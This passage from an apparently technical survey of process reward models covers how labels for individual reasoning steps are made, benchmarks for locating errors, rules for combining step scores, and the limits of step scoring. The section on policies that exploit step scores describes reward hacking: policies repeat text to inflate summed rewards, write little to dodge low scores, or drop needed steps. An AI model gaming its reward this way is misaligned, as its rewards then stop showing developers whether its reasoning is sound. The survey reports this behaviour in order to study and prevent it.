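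A 70-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate human-written solutions, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one. Among solutions with the right answer, trace error is the share whose reasoning is wrong.

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
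| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The process and outcome reward models both reduced trace error a lot, and the difference between them is well within the noise. Although the outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on final-answer labels, it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad steps may be more likely to lead to good outcomes.

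Rewarding answers directly worked less well. A policy trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of answers wrong under majority voting, close to the imitation model's 22.3%, but its trace error was 19.8%. In one solution, it correctly doubled a daily total of six face masks to get the two-day total, but gave the reason that "there are 2 days in a day".

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and many more labels. Their PRM800K dataset covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and moved toward the solution, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They usually stopped at the first negative step. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them toward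 its method.

OpenAI admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of the screening questions. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. That is closer to a worst case than an estimate, because 75% was the minimum score and OpenAI removed labelers whose work later got worse.

For most of the project, OpenAI selected solutions for labelling that its current PRM rated highly but that had wrong answers, since the PRM must have missed a mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, a similar strategy made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. However, the resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains few solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

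The PRM chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems, picking from 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions to each, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They used the large PRM to label solutions for smaller reward models in place of people, and compared three kinds of label:

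- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, positive only if every step passed
- a check of the final answer

Step labels produced the best reward model, followed by whole-solution labels and then answer checks. Whole-solution labels did better than answer checks because they don't count a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels did better still because they also show where the mistake is. However, the experiment treats the large PRM's labels as correct even when they are wrong.

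Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference because the earlier study had too few step labels. The two studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their study doesn't show how often the reasoning was sound.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them in *Math-Shepherd* with an automatic estimate of each step's value. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it eight times and counted how many continuations reached the known answer. If six did, the step's soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1 if even one of the eight succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit more easily into ordinary language model training. They labeled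 about 440,000 solutions this way.

Eight samples give a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.15. Hard labels can also mark correct steps as bad when the problem is difficult. If a model solves the problem only 10% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations fail in 43% of cases, which produces a bad label.

The choice of label matters a great deal if the PRM's job is to find mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, report results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can locate the first wrong step. Two PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model family scored 56.5 after training on PRM800K and 28.9 after training on Math-Shepherd's labels, even though the second had more training examples. (The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.)

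Sampling continuations from every step is also slow. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, instead measure how a step changes the probability a model gives to the right answer and to several wrong ones:

step reward = change in ln p(right answer) − average change in ln p(wrong answer)

If a step in the egg problem doubles the probability of 32 and halves the probability of each wrong answer, its reward is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. Scoring steps this way took 84% less time than generating eight continuations per step and used 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM also scored higher on PRMBench, another test of step judgments (58.8 against 38.8). The rewards were noisy for early steps, when the model was still far from an answer. The method also measures how much a step shifts probability toward the correct answer, rather than whether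 the step is sound, so "Egg problems always have the answer 32" would probably earn a high reward.

Exact labels are possible when a program can work out the consequences of every step. Pisano and Navigli generated nearly a million steps from planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A planning program finds the best solution from any position, so fixed rules can grade each move.

| Move | Label |
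|---|---|
| Impossible in the current position | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the solver to backtrack | 0.5 |
| Valid but not part of a best solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a best solution | 1 |

These numbers are grades, not probabilities, and they measure both correctness and progress on a single scale. Adding the puzzles to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved PRMs on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

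### Progress measured with another model

A policy's own success rate is sometimes a poor measure of progress. If a policy almost never solves a certain problem, whether its first step is good or bad, both steps appear to make no progress. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2025) avoids this problem by measuring progress with a different model, called the prover.

For example, a prover might solve the problem 30% of the time from the start, 60% of the time after the good step and 10% of the time after the bad one. The steps then score +0.3 and −0.2. A prover that always succeeded would be useless, since it would recover from the bad step too. Setlur and colleagues showed mathematically that a prover can help even if it is weaker than the policy, as long as it distinguishes good steps from bad ones and isn't too different from the policy. Lee and colleagues give the full reward as:

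step reward = policy's value after the step + α × (prover's value after − prover's value before)

Here α sets the weight given to progress. *SPRM* (2026) similarly aims to credit each step with its marginal contribution to the outcome. It uses a step's credit label only if a second estimate, based on counterfactuals, has the same sign.

Zhao and colleagues label a step good if the estimated chance of success after it is at least 80% of the chance before it. A step that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.60 just passes, while one that lowers it to 0.50 fails. Hard labels would accept both. On ProcessBench, the 80% rule scored 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. A stricter rule, that the chance must not fall at all, scored 72.3. Sampling noise may explain the lower score, because a step that leaves the true chance unchanged will often appear to lower it slightly.

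### Models that judge steps

Zhao and colleagues used these labels to train GenPRM, a generative PRM. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program to check the step, receives the program's output and then answers Yes or No. The step's score is the probability of Yes. Averaging several such judgments makes the score more reliable.

Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the analyses and programs for the training examples. A solution was kept only if its progress labels matched a judge model's verdicts on every step. This filter removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples.

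A 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one judgment per step and 80.5 with eight. A version trained on the same labels to answer Yes or No immediately scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight judgments, a model trained only to write analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only to write and run code scored 69.6. GenPRM copied some of this ability from QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 without being trained as a PRM.

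Other recent methods don't start from step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generative PRM learns to judge steps from labels for whole solutions only. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks, and labels each step with the model's confidence in these routing choices. This confidence doesn't directly measure correctness, value or progress, so its usefulness as a label depends on how well it correlates with them.

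Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or known answers. They take a solution, guess where the first mistake is, and write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step with the suspected mistake. A language model then gives the probability of each sign. If it gives 0.9 and 0.8 to the plus signs after the first two steps and 0.7 to a minus sign after the third, the guess that the first mistake is at step 3 scores ln(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about −0.69. They score several solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train the PRM to find the guesses with the highest joint score.

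The resulting PRM averaged 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same language model scored each solution separately. The PRM is still much worse than GenPRM at finding mistakes.

### From step scores to a single score

Choosing between solutions requires a single overall score for each. Suppose solution 1 has four steps, with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and solution 2 has ten steps that each score 0.88.

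| Rule | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 | 0.28 | Solution 1 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.88 | Solution 2 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.88 | Solution 2 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.88 | Solution 1 |

Solution 1 has a step that is probably wrong, but its product is still higher because solution 2 has more steps. If solution 2 had nine steps instead of ten, its product would be 0.32, which is higher than solution 1's.

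The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A longer solution should then score lower, because it has more chances to go wrong. But if the PRM gives every sound step 0.88 only because it is underconfident, the product penalizes length for no good reason.

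If the scores are values, the last one already estimates the chance that the finished solution is right, and multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. Progress scores measure the change in value at each step, so they should be added to give the total change from start to finish.

In practice, the method of combining step scores has often mattered little. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Math-Shepherd* used the minimum, and Lee and colleagues used the average. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the last score did marginally better than the product, even though their PRM is meant to estimate correctness.

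### Choosing among samples

A PRM can pick the best of several solutions without changing the policy. In the *Math-Shepherd* tests, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each problem. On competition mathematics, the PRM chose a correct solution 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM. On easier word problems, the figures were 93.2% and 91.8%. Setlur and colleagues report that searching for solutions with their progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

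Recent results suggest that the type of label may matter less for choosing among solutions than for finding mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs on choosing the best of eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter math model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, and their own label-free PRM scored 60.1%. The Math-Shepherd PRM and one trained on PRM800K both scored 60.4%, although the first scored 31.5 on ProcessBench and the second 56.5.

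A PRM may not need to locate mistakes precisely to choose a right answer. It can penalize the wrong step in a flawed solution, or give a high score to a false positive (a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning), and still pick the right final answer. The test may also not separate the PRMs well, because even a perfect selector would have scored only 69.1%, and results on individual benchmarks varied by up to 2.2 points between runs.

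PRMs help more when the policy is weak. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the label-free PRM raised average accuracy from 14.6% with one solution to 31.7% with 256. Using it to guide a search through partial solutions beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points. With larger policies, the PRM helped less, and majority voting, which needs no reward model, was competitive.

### Giving credit during training

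A PRM can also supply rewards while the policy is being trained. *Math-Shepherd* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a reward after every step. The policy's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM gave one reward at the end. On word problems, it rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with the ORM. Setlur and colleagues found that training with progress rewards was six times as sample-efficient as training with an ORM.

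These studies compare PRMs with ORMs, but the usual reward today is a direct answer check. Gadetsky and colleagues compared their label-free PRM with such a check. They based the credit for a solution on roughly its lowest step score. If the scores were added instead, a policy could increase its reward by writing extra steps.

| Policy | Trained with an answer check | Trained with the label-free PRM |
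|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% |

The figures are average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The PRM was trained without any known answers, yet it improved final answers more than checking them did. One possible reason is that it was built from a 14-billion-parameter model, so the smaller policies may have benefited from its knowledge as well as from step-by-step credit. A PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions was less reliable, because the policies quickly learned to exploit it.

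Step scores may help most when a task is long and the policy rarely succeeds. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Household episodes could last 50 steps. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 household groups and 14 of 16 shopping groups, so the agent could learn nothing about the task from a group-relative outcome reward in those groups.

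Their method, DM-PRM, uses an existing "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. It receives the record of an episode, including whether the episode succeeded, and for each step is asked whether the step made progress toward completing the task. The researchers did no training of their own on the decision model. They standardize its answers and add them to the usual advantage:

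step advantage = outcome advantage + w × (step score − mean score) / standard deviation of scores

The weight w sets how much the step scores count. Suppose all attempts at a household task fail, so the outcome advantage is zero, and the step scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With w = 1, opening a fridge that might contain the required food, scored at 0.8, gets an advantage of +2, and repeating an action that did nothing, scored at 0.05, gets −1.

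| Task | Outcome reward only | With DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Household, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| Household, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| Shopping | 59.1% | 72.2% |

Fan and colleagues found smaller gains, of 2 to 7 points, when they added DM-PRM to methods that already estimate step credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. Scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per household run.

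The agent's performance depended on what the scores measured. When the researchers replaced the decision model with a rule that penalized only invalid, repeated or ineffective actions, the agent learned to spend more time looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.4% of the household tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 72.1% for DM-PRM, though each figure comes from a single run.

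Even good step scores can train the wrong behavior if they are compared with the wrong average. Early in training, the shopping agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored low and searching scored high. Standardizing the scores across all steps therefore trained it to search more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

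DM-PRM rewards useful actions, so its success doesn't show that asking the same kind of question would make written reasoning more valid. The decision model is also proprietary, and the tests covered only one small policy and two environments.

The best weight for step scores may change during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos. Outcome rewards alone raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a process reward with a fixed weight gave worse results, because agents learned to collect the process reward while completing fewer tasks. When the weight shrank during training, the score reached 0.447.

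## Where step-by-step scoring falls short

A process reward model (PRM) can be good at choosing right answers but poor at finding mistakes. Researchers now directly test how well PRMs find mistakes.

### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that every step is correct. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training labeled the solutions, and a solution stayed in the set only if three of at most five experts agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, so the benchmark probably underrepresents reasoning that is hard to judge.

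Experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those that did so on the hardest problems.

The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model can't do well by giving every solution the same verdict. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a PRM that recognized 95.0% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The average of those two accuracies is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7.

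Guessing an error's location from where errors usually occur doesn't work well either. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the best guess based on position alone found the first error in 19% to 23% of flawed solutions, depending on problem difficulty. Two small general-purpose models found it in 32% to 52%.

The table shows F1 scores for several models. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present GPRM in *GPRM*, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* presents TCRM.

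| Model | Source of training labels | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | Not trained as a PRM | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations confirmed by a judge model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model's analyses, then difficult human-labeled cases | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
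| TCRM-Llama3.1-8B | Final answers only | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |

GPRM, from November 2026, does well for its size, but o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, still has the top score in the GPRM developers' comparison, at 87.9. The comparison includes no newer closed models, so the best current models can probably do better. Small differences between papers' scores also mean little. For example, some PRMs output a number instead of a verdict, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chose the cutoff for these that gave the best F1 on one part of the benchmark itself.

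### More kinds of fault

ProcessBench treats all errors alike. For *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o instead inserted a particular kind of fault into each correct solution. The 6,216 cases cover simplicity (unnecessary or circular steps), soundness (false or inconsistent steps) and sensitivity (missing conditions, subtle traps and unfamiliar but correct solutions). The scores below are based on F1 for individual steps.

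| What the model has to notice | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.4 | 69.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| Statements that contradict known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 |
| Steps that contradict one another | 85.0 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Rules used where they don't apply | 81.3 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| False statements made with confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
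| Missing conditions | 81.6 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Subtle traps | 82.1 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| That different correct solutions are correct | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

Both PRMs are best at detecting confident errors, which crowdworkers tend to miss, though GPT-4o inserted these errors and its wording may make them easier to recognize. They are worst at detecting redundancy, circularity and missing conditions, where a step may be true in itself and the fault lies in how it relates to the rest of the solution. The row about different correct solutions is not very informative, because a model can score well on it by accepting everything. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 98.0 there but only 49.7 overall. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved just over 92% of the insertions, so some labels are also wrong.

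### Labels that depend on what happens next

Labels from sampled continuations can mark a correct step as bad when the problem is hard. They can also mark a wrong step as good, because a continuation may correct the mistake or contain a second one that cancels it out.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using continuations and once using a judge model that checked each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on continuation labels scored 40.1 and the one trained on the judge model's labels scored 46.5. A third PRM, trained on about 264,000 human-labeled samples, scored 56.5.

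Results on the hardest problems are consistent with both kinds of labeling error. The continuation-trained PRM accepted only 54.4% of sound solutions, compared with 95.4% for the judge-trained one. It also located fewer of the real errors, 12.1% against 22.3%.

When the three PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions, their order reversed. The continuation-trained PRM averaged 65.9%, the judge-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%, all below the 66.2% for majority voting. The differences are small, but a plausible reason for the reversal is that best-of-eight tests score only the final answer, so they penalize a PRM for rejecting a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

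The researchers also looked at 259 ProcessBench solutions to some of the hardest problems, all of which reached the right answer despite an error. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%. Four other public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that PRMs optimized for choosing answers become more like outcome reward models.

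Requiring more continuations to succeed before a step counted as good made the PRMs worse, plausibly because it mislabeled more correct steps. It worked better to keep a solution only if the continuations and the judge pointed to the same first error. This kept about 40% of the data, and training on that 40% worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which the team trained on data filtered this way, located the error in 64.5% of the 259 flawed solutions.

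### Traces that correct themselves

ProcessBench labels only the first error in a solution because it is unclear whether the steps after an error should count as correct. This rule suits short solutions that never go back to revise earlier steps, and the solutions in ProcessBench average only five to nine steps.

Step-by-step scoring works less well for a trace that corrects itself, such as "Each box holds 10 eggs, so 3 × 10 = 30. Wait, the question says 12, so 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32." The first step is wrong, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the whole trace gets its lowest step score, it scores no higher than a trace that leaves the mistake uncorrected. Training on such scores could teach a policy not to test tentative ideas in writing. Human labels don't help much here, since the labelers for PRM800K usually stopped at the first bad step, leaving few examples of recovery.

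A conventional PRM judges each step using only the solution up to that point, so it can't account for later corrections. GPRM also receives the later steps, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Before giving a verdict on a step, it generates a short analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps support it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it helps answer the original question.

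The model marked the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the model no longer mistaking detours for errors.

But judging a step by what follows risks counting a false step as correct because the trace later recovers, which is the same weakness that labels based on continuations have. The PRM would need to distinguish a trace in which the policy explicitly retracts a false claim from one containing "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 4 = 32", where a second error hides the first. Reading ahead also takes more compute when a PRM guides a search, because the policy must finish each candidate solution before the PRM can score its next step.

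### Valid steps, invalid argument

Suppose a problem asks for every positive number x such that x² = 3x, and the solution reads "If x = 3, then x² = 9 and 3x = 9. So the answer is 3." The calculations and the answer are right, but the solution doesn't rule out other positive values of x. Because the error is a missing step, a PRM has no false calculation to mark. Annotators can mark the step that needed the missing one as wrong, and ProcessBench's guidelines count missing justifications as errors. PRMBench's scores for missing conditions suggest that this is harder for PRMs.

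The rule that combines step scores can favor solutions that skip steps. If a solution has three steps that each score 0.9, their product is 0.73. If one step is deleted and the other two keep their scores, the product rises to 0.81, so the solution with a gap scores higher. The geometric mean, which takes the cube root of a product of three scores and the square root of a product of two, is 0.9 in both cases.

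*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how often this changes which solution a PRM selects. Each problem had 32 solutions from the same model. Zheng deleted a step from one solution, aiming to leave a gap in the argument but keep the same final answer, and replaced one of the other solutions with the edited version. Both rules then used the same step scores.

The selection changed more often under the product in all 14 comparisons, which covered seven scoring models and two sets of problems. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 comparisons. Zheng also repeated the analysis without the cases in which the edited version had replaced a solution that either rule originally preferred. Every remaining change was a switch to the solution with the deleted step.

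The effect was much smaller for the Qwen PRM. On 397 grade-school problems, its selection changed 12 times under the product and 7 times under the geometric mean. On 302 competition problems, it changed 17 and 11 times. These differences could be due to chance.

When no solution had been edited, the two rules also selected about the same number of right answers from the Qwen PRM's scores. Each selected 447 right answers on 500 grade-school problems, and they selected 372 and 369 on 500 competition problems. But they selected different solutions to 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the competition problems. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which argument a rule selects, though Zheng points out that a different choice isn't necessarily a worse one.

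Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, as expected from what the scores mean.

### What counts as a step

Even in mathematics, the boundaries between steps are partly arbitrary. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, some models' steps were incomplete fragments, while other models put several inferences into one paragraph. They then had a language model divide every solution again to make the steps more uniform. Without a common standard, the product rule, which multiplies the step scores, could give the same reasoning 0.9 as one step but 0.73 as three steps scored 0.9 each.

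Ordinary prose is harder to divide into steps. A paragraph in a legal or historical argument may state a claim, support it and qualify it, and the qualification may change what the first sentence means. Scoring each sentence would separate claims from their support, but scoring the paragraph as one step would not show where in it a fault lies. Grading the whole argument does not require dividing it into steps.

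Steps are easier to separate when an agent acts in an environment, because each action can count as a step. The first bad action is still hard to identify. On Agent Error Bench, which covers household tasks, online shopping and general-assistant tasks, GPRM-14B found it in 54.0% of cases. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% when asked directly and in 45.0% with a specialized debugging method. When GPRM-14B also had to identify which part of the agent had failed, it was right in only 39.0% of cases.

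Most existing PRMs were trained on mathematics or general reasoning, so researchers in other fields often need to train their own. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests, which correctly judged 77% of human-verified steps. For reasoning about images, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a top overall F1 of 62.2 on a benchmark of nearly 27,000 human-labeled steps. That F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores.

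### Policies that exploit step scores

If a policy's reward is the sum of its step scores, the policy can double its reward by repeating itself. Ten steps that score 0.9 each give a reward of 9, and twenty give 18.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math policy with different process reward models (PRMs), without checking final answers in the reward. With a standard PRM, and with another trained to rank neighboring steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The responses became very long and consisted largely of repeated text.

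One remedy, from *Stop Summation* (2025), bases a step's credit on the lowest score from that step onward instead of the sum. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the first step's credit is 0.4, and ten more steps at 0.9 don't change it. The policy has to improve its weakest step to earn more. But a policy could also avoid a low minimum by writing very little that the PRM might score low. According to Zhang, Shan and colleagues, *Stop Summation* acknowledges that policies tend to exploit this method when there is no answer check.

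Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose conditional reward modeling (CRM) instead. Their model estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to make the right answer unreachable, given that all earlier steps were fine. The rewards are:

step reward = ln(1 − h)

sum of the step rewards = ln(estimated probability that the solution never goes wrong)

If three steps have h values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, their rewards, log(1 − h), are −0.05, −0.05 and −0.36. The sum is −0.46, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.63. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding can't raise the total. But deleting a necessary step removes its negative reward, which may raise the total unless the model assigns a higher h to the steps that depended on it.

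Without an answer check, the policy trained with CRM solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 26.6% for the minimum-based method and 10.0% for the standard PRM. The exam has only 30 problems, so these figures correspond to 13, 8 and 3 right answers. On a set of 500 competition problems, the scores were closer, at 77.8%, 76.0% and 71.6%.

CRM makes the reward harder to exploit, but the reward still doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. The training method assumes that if a solution's answer is right, every step is right too. The egg solution, with its two canceling errors, would therefore count as good reasoning throughout.

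### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and decided not to use them. In the January 2025 report on the model, Guo and colleagues gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, policies exploit a learned PRM, and retraining it takes resources and complicates training. The team accepted that PRMs can help rank solutions or guide a search, but found the advantage too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

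Researchers have made the most progress on the second problem. Filtering labels and having PRMs write out their analysis have both raised ProcessBench scores a lot. Stronger general models help too. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* reports that using a stronger model to supply the labels helped its PRM more than making the PRM larger did. Some of the difficulty in 2025 probably arose because models weren't yet good enough at mathematics to judge each other's steps.

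There is less evidence of progress in stopping policies from exploiting errors in the scorer. CRM and the label-free PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues both trained policies without an answer check, but those policies had at most 7 billion parameters. A larger policy, trained for longer, has more chances to find such errors. A better judge also doesn't settle where one step ends and the next begins, although step scores have worked well for agents, whose actions are already separate.

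### Whether learning requires step rewards

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the assumption that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step-by-step rewards. They compare a dataset of H-step solutions that gives the reward for every step with a version that gives only the total reward. They prove that the total is enough to learn a good policy, and that the extra data required grows at most as a power of H.

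The result depends on how well the data covers what the new policy will do. There are two ways to measure this:

step coverage = the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a situation to how often the data-collecting policy did

trajectory coverage = the same ratio for whole solutions

Lower coverage numbers are better. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and situations differ only in how many choices have been made. The data comes from a policy that chose at random, while the new policy always picks the first option. The new policy takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one did, so step coverage is 2. It produces its complete sequence 2²⁰ times as often, so trajectory coverage is about a million.

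Researchers had thought that learning from totals required good trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues show that good step coverage is enough. Their method finds the step rewards that best explain the observed totals, then uses them as if someone had recorded them. With high probability, the error in estimating any policy's expected reward is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R| / δ) / n)

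Here C is the step coverage, n is the number of solutions in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions considered and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The proof relies on situations that many solutions pass through. If the learned rewards had large, varying errors before such a situation, the errors in the totals would vary too, so accurate totals also limit the errors within each part.

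This bound grows only as a power of H, but it still requires eight times as much data for the same accuracy when solutions become twice as long and C is unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those under consideration and that the data was collected in advance. Most training of reasoning models instead collects new solutions as the policy changes, a case that Jia and colleagues leave for future work.

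Step coverage is also less useful for language models. It helps when different solutions pass through the same situation, but if a situation is all the text written so far, solutions that begin differently can never do so. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory coverage. The comparison between the two kinds of reward still holds, but the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data for both.

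More importantly, the theorem is about earning a high total reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a policy that writes the egg solution, with its two canceling errors, counts as successful. The theorem assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Human validity labels don't fit this assumption, because an annotator would mark "3 × 12 = 38" as wrong even though the final answer is right. Such labels contain information that even an unlimited number of final answers might not reveal.

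A second theorem concerns rewards that researchers estimate by sampling continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding progress, the change in the chance of success, leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy, because the total reward counts the same promising position again at every step. This supports using progress scores, but again only for reaching the right outcome.

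In practice, PRMs trained only on outcomes learn something about individual steps. *SPRM* trains a small model to predict from a solution's steps whether it succeeded, then divides the prediction among the steps. It adds a second score for whether similar steps in other solutions tend to lead to right answers. SPRM averages about 60 on ProcessBench, well above TCRM's 44.9 but far below the best PRMs trained on step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for finding errors.

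## Scoring a whole argument: proof verifiers, rubrics and separate quality scores

Step scores tend to miss gaps in an argument whose individual steps are all true. A grader that processes the whole argument is more likely to detect them. Developers have built such graders to check mathematical proofs for flaws, to compare responses against rubrics, and to score several qualities separately before adding up the scores.

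### Training a model to mark proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for going beyond final-answer rewards. These rewards can credit flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, and many mathematical tasks, such as proving a statement, have no final answer to check. The paper adds that models trained on final answers still write many invalid proofs and often declare flawed proofs valid.

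Their system starts with a verifier, a language model that receives a problem and a proof but no reference solution. It analyzes the proof's flaws in writing, then scores the proof.

| Score | What the proof is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | Fatal errors or critical gaps |

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. The verifier then learned to reproduce the experts' scores:

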